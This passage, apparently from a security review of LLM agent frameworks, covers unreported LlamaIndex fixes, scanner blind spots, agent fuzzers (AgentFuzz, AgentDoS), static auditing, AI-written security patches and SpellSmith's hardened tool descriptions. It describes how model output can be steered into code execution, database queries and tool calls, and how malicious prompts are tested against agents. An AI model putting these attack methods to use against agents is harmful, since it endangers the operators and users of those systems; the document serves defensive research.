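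A week after the report, LlamaIndex released version 0.14.20, which removed the dataset code. The developers described the change as "remaining cleanup". Ponte concludes that they silently fixed the flaw and completed the repair in two later changes, one of them labelled as a typo.

The deletion fits his account, but he inferred the motive, and projects also delete old code for other reasons. His timeline is also inconsistent, because he credits version 0.14.21, released on April 20, with introducing a fix that he dates to May 3.

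The motive makes little difference to an operator. If Ponte is right about the flaw, anyone still running 0.14.19 has a reason to upgrade but no CVE record to learn about it from. He found no alerts for it in two common scanners, and recommends version 0.14.21 or later. The CVE system allows a record to be labelled "disputed", which would have alerted operators without settling the argument.

### What dependency scanners miss

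A dependency scanner looks up the name and version of each package an application uses in a database of advisories, so it cannot report a flaw that has no record there. Of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues found in tool servers, 18 came from GitHub discussions rather than the US National Vulnerability Database. huntr's list for LlamaIndex includes two 2024 reports, both about code execution, that were rated critical and earned $1,500 each but are listed without a CVE number.

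Some flaws reach advisory databases long after disclosure. CVE-2024-3271, the underscore flaw, became public in April 2024, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-396* (2026) shows that the Python advisory database did not list it until June 29, 2026. A scanner that also used GitHub's database could have detected it sooner.

Splitting a framework into many packages causes a different problem, because each package has its own version numbers. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-6211* (2025) covers a flaw in LlamaIndex's DocugamiReader that could make one piece of a document overwrite another. Its description gives 0.3.1 as the fixed version, which is correct for DocugamiReader's own package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2606* (2026) lists 0.12.41 as the fixed version of the main llama-index package. An operator running llama-index 0.12.30 who read only the first description would wrongly think the installation was safe.

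Even a complete database covers only flaws that someone has found. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open language models. Half of the vulnerabilities in the packages that code used had existed for more than 56 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months for Python packages generally.

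Among 52 model repositories, about three-quarters of those that listed their dependencies included at least one vulnerable version, and only 17.3% of all 52 had merged a change to address a vulnerability. These repositories are not agent frameworks, but they rely on many of the same Python libraries.

### Tools that examine the application itself

Other tools look for dangerous code directly, so they can find flaws that have no CVE. LLMSmith did this by tracing function calls without running the program. Such tracing is difficult with agents, because the model picks a tool by name while the program runs, so the code alone may not show which function the program will call.

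Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* by running the agent. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that tries many inputs to see which cause trouble. It first finds chains of function calls that end in known sinks. A language model then uses the function and class names in each chain to write ordinary requests likely to activate it. AgentFuzz measures how close each request gets to the sink, rewrites the promising ones and checks whether any trigger the flaw.

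The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of them. They confirmed that all 34 were exploitable, and 23 have CVE identifiers. Another team's paper, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, applies a similar method to requests that exhaust an agent's resources. Its tool, AgentDoS, found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz was 33 times as precise as LLMSmith, which implies that only about 3% of LLMSmith's warnings about the applications tested were correct. LLMSmith raised far fewer false alarms when its developers used it to analyse frameworks. Tracing calls probably works better inside a library than across a whole application, which may explain the difference.

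AgentFuzz looks only for sinks that its developers specified, and the researchers tested it only on agents with a web service. It can trigger a flaw only if a live model chooses the right tool, so a failure to trigger one does not prove that the code is safe.

Agent Audit, described in *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), is quicker and simpler. It reads an application's Python code and configuration files without running anything, and can finish in under a second. It gives more weight to a dangerous operation inside a function that the model can call as a tool, and looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions. On 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten and raised no false alarms.

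The comparison favours Agent Audit, because its developers built the test set and more than half of the flaws involved passwords or tool-server settings. Semgrep is poorly suited to checking such settings. Agent Audit also does not follow data from one function to another, so it could miss flaws that span several calls, like those LLMSmith traced. It is probably most useful for catching simple mistakes in a developer's own tools, such as a calculator at Miller's that passes the model's text straight to `eval`, and much less useful for finding flaws deep inside a framework.

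Once a flaw is found, developers must decide what to give up to fix it. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces 221 vulnerabilities in agent applications to 15 root causes and describes trade-offs in mitigation as inevitable. Ma and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists only 159 patches for that study, though some of the remaining flaws may have fixes that nobody linked to them.

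### Automated repair

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI could write the fixes. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models, giving each a description of the flaw with any hints about the solution removed. Two of the tools could handle only Python projects. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every attack in a set of security tests and passed every functional test, which checked that legitimate uses still worked. The security tests included variations on the original attack, so a patch that recognised only one malicious input would fail.

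On average, the combinations of repair tool and model repaired 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws, 10.8 percentage points less than for other flaws in language-model software. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 model-mediated flaws (54%) and 56% of the others, so newer models may narrow the gap.

The results varied much more between types of model-mediated flaw. The table adds up all 20 combinations.

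| What happens to the model's output | Repair attempts | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs it as code | 400 | 135 (34%) |
| A database runs it as a query | 132 | 16 (12%) |
| It selects or controls a tool | 116 | 12 (10%) |
| A web page displays it | 64 | 5 (8%) |
| Other code parses it | 60 | 33 (55%) |

The last row covers only three different flaws, so its high rate means little. The researchers think that code-execution flaws are easier to repair because the program contains an obvious call to `exec` or `eval`. With a database or a tool, the repairer has to work out which uses are legitimate. The developers' own fixes suggest the same difficulty, since they changed a median of 43 lines for model-mediated flaws and 14 for the others.

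Ma and colleagues report that 469 of 670 patches failed. Of those failures, 72.3% passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. This group includes 219 patches that kept the application working but left it open to attack, and 120 that stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate use.

The 219 patches are the more dangerous ones, because a project that ran only its usual tests would have accepted them. More than half of the patches that passed the functional tests were still exploitable. A maintainer who uses AI to write a security fix therefore needs tests that attack the repaired code in several ways. Successful repairs cost between a few cents and about $10 each, so writing good tests may well take more effort than producing the patch.

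Shi and colleagues propose changing the text the model reads rather than the vulnerable code. Their system, SpellSmith, adds security guidance to each tool's description and has the model review a planned tool call before making it. In their tests with 792 malicious prompts, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time. This could help when a server's maintainers are slow to respond, since an operator may be able to change a description without understanding the code.

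SpellSmith still depends on the model following written instructions, and in the TicketOracle experiment a hardened prompt made one model easier to attack indirectly. Shi and colleagues also assume that attackers can reach the tool only through the model, so better descriptions would not stop someone who could send requests directly to the tool.
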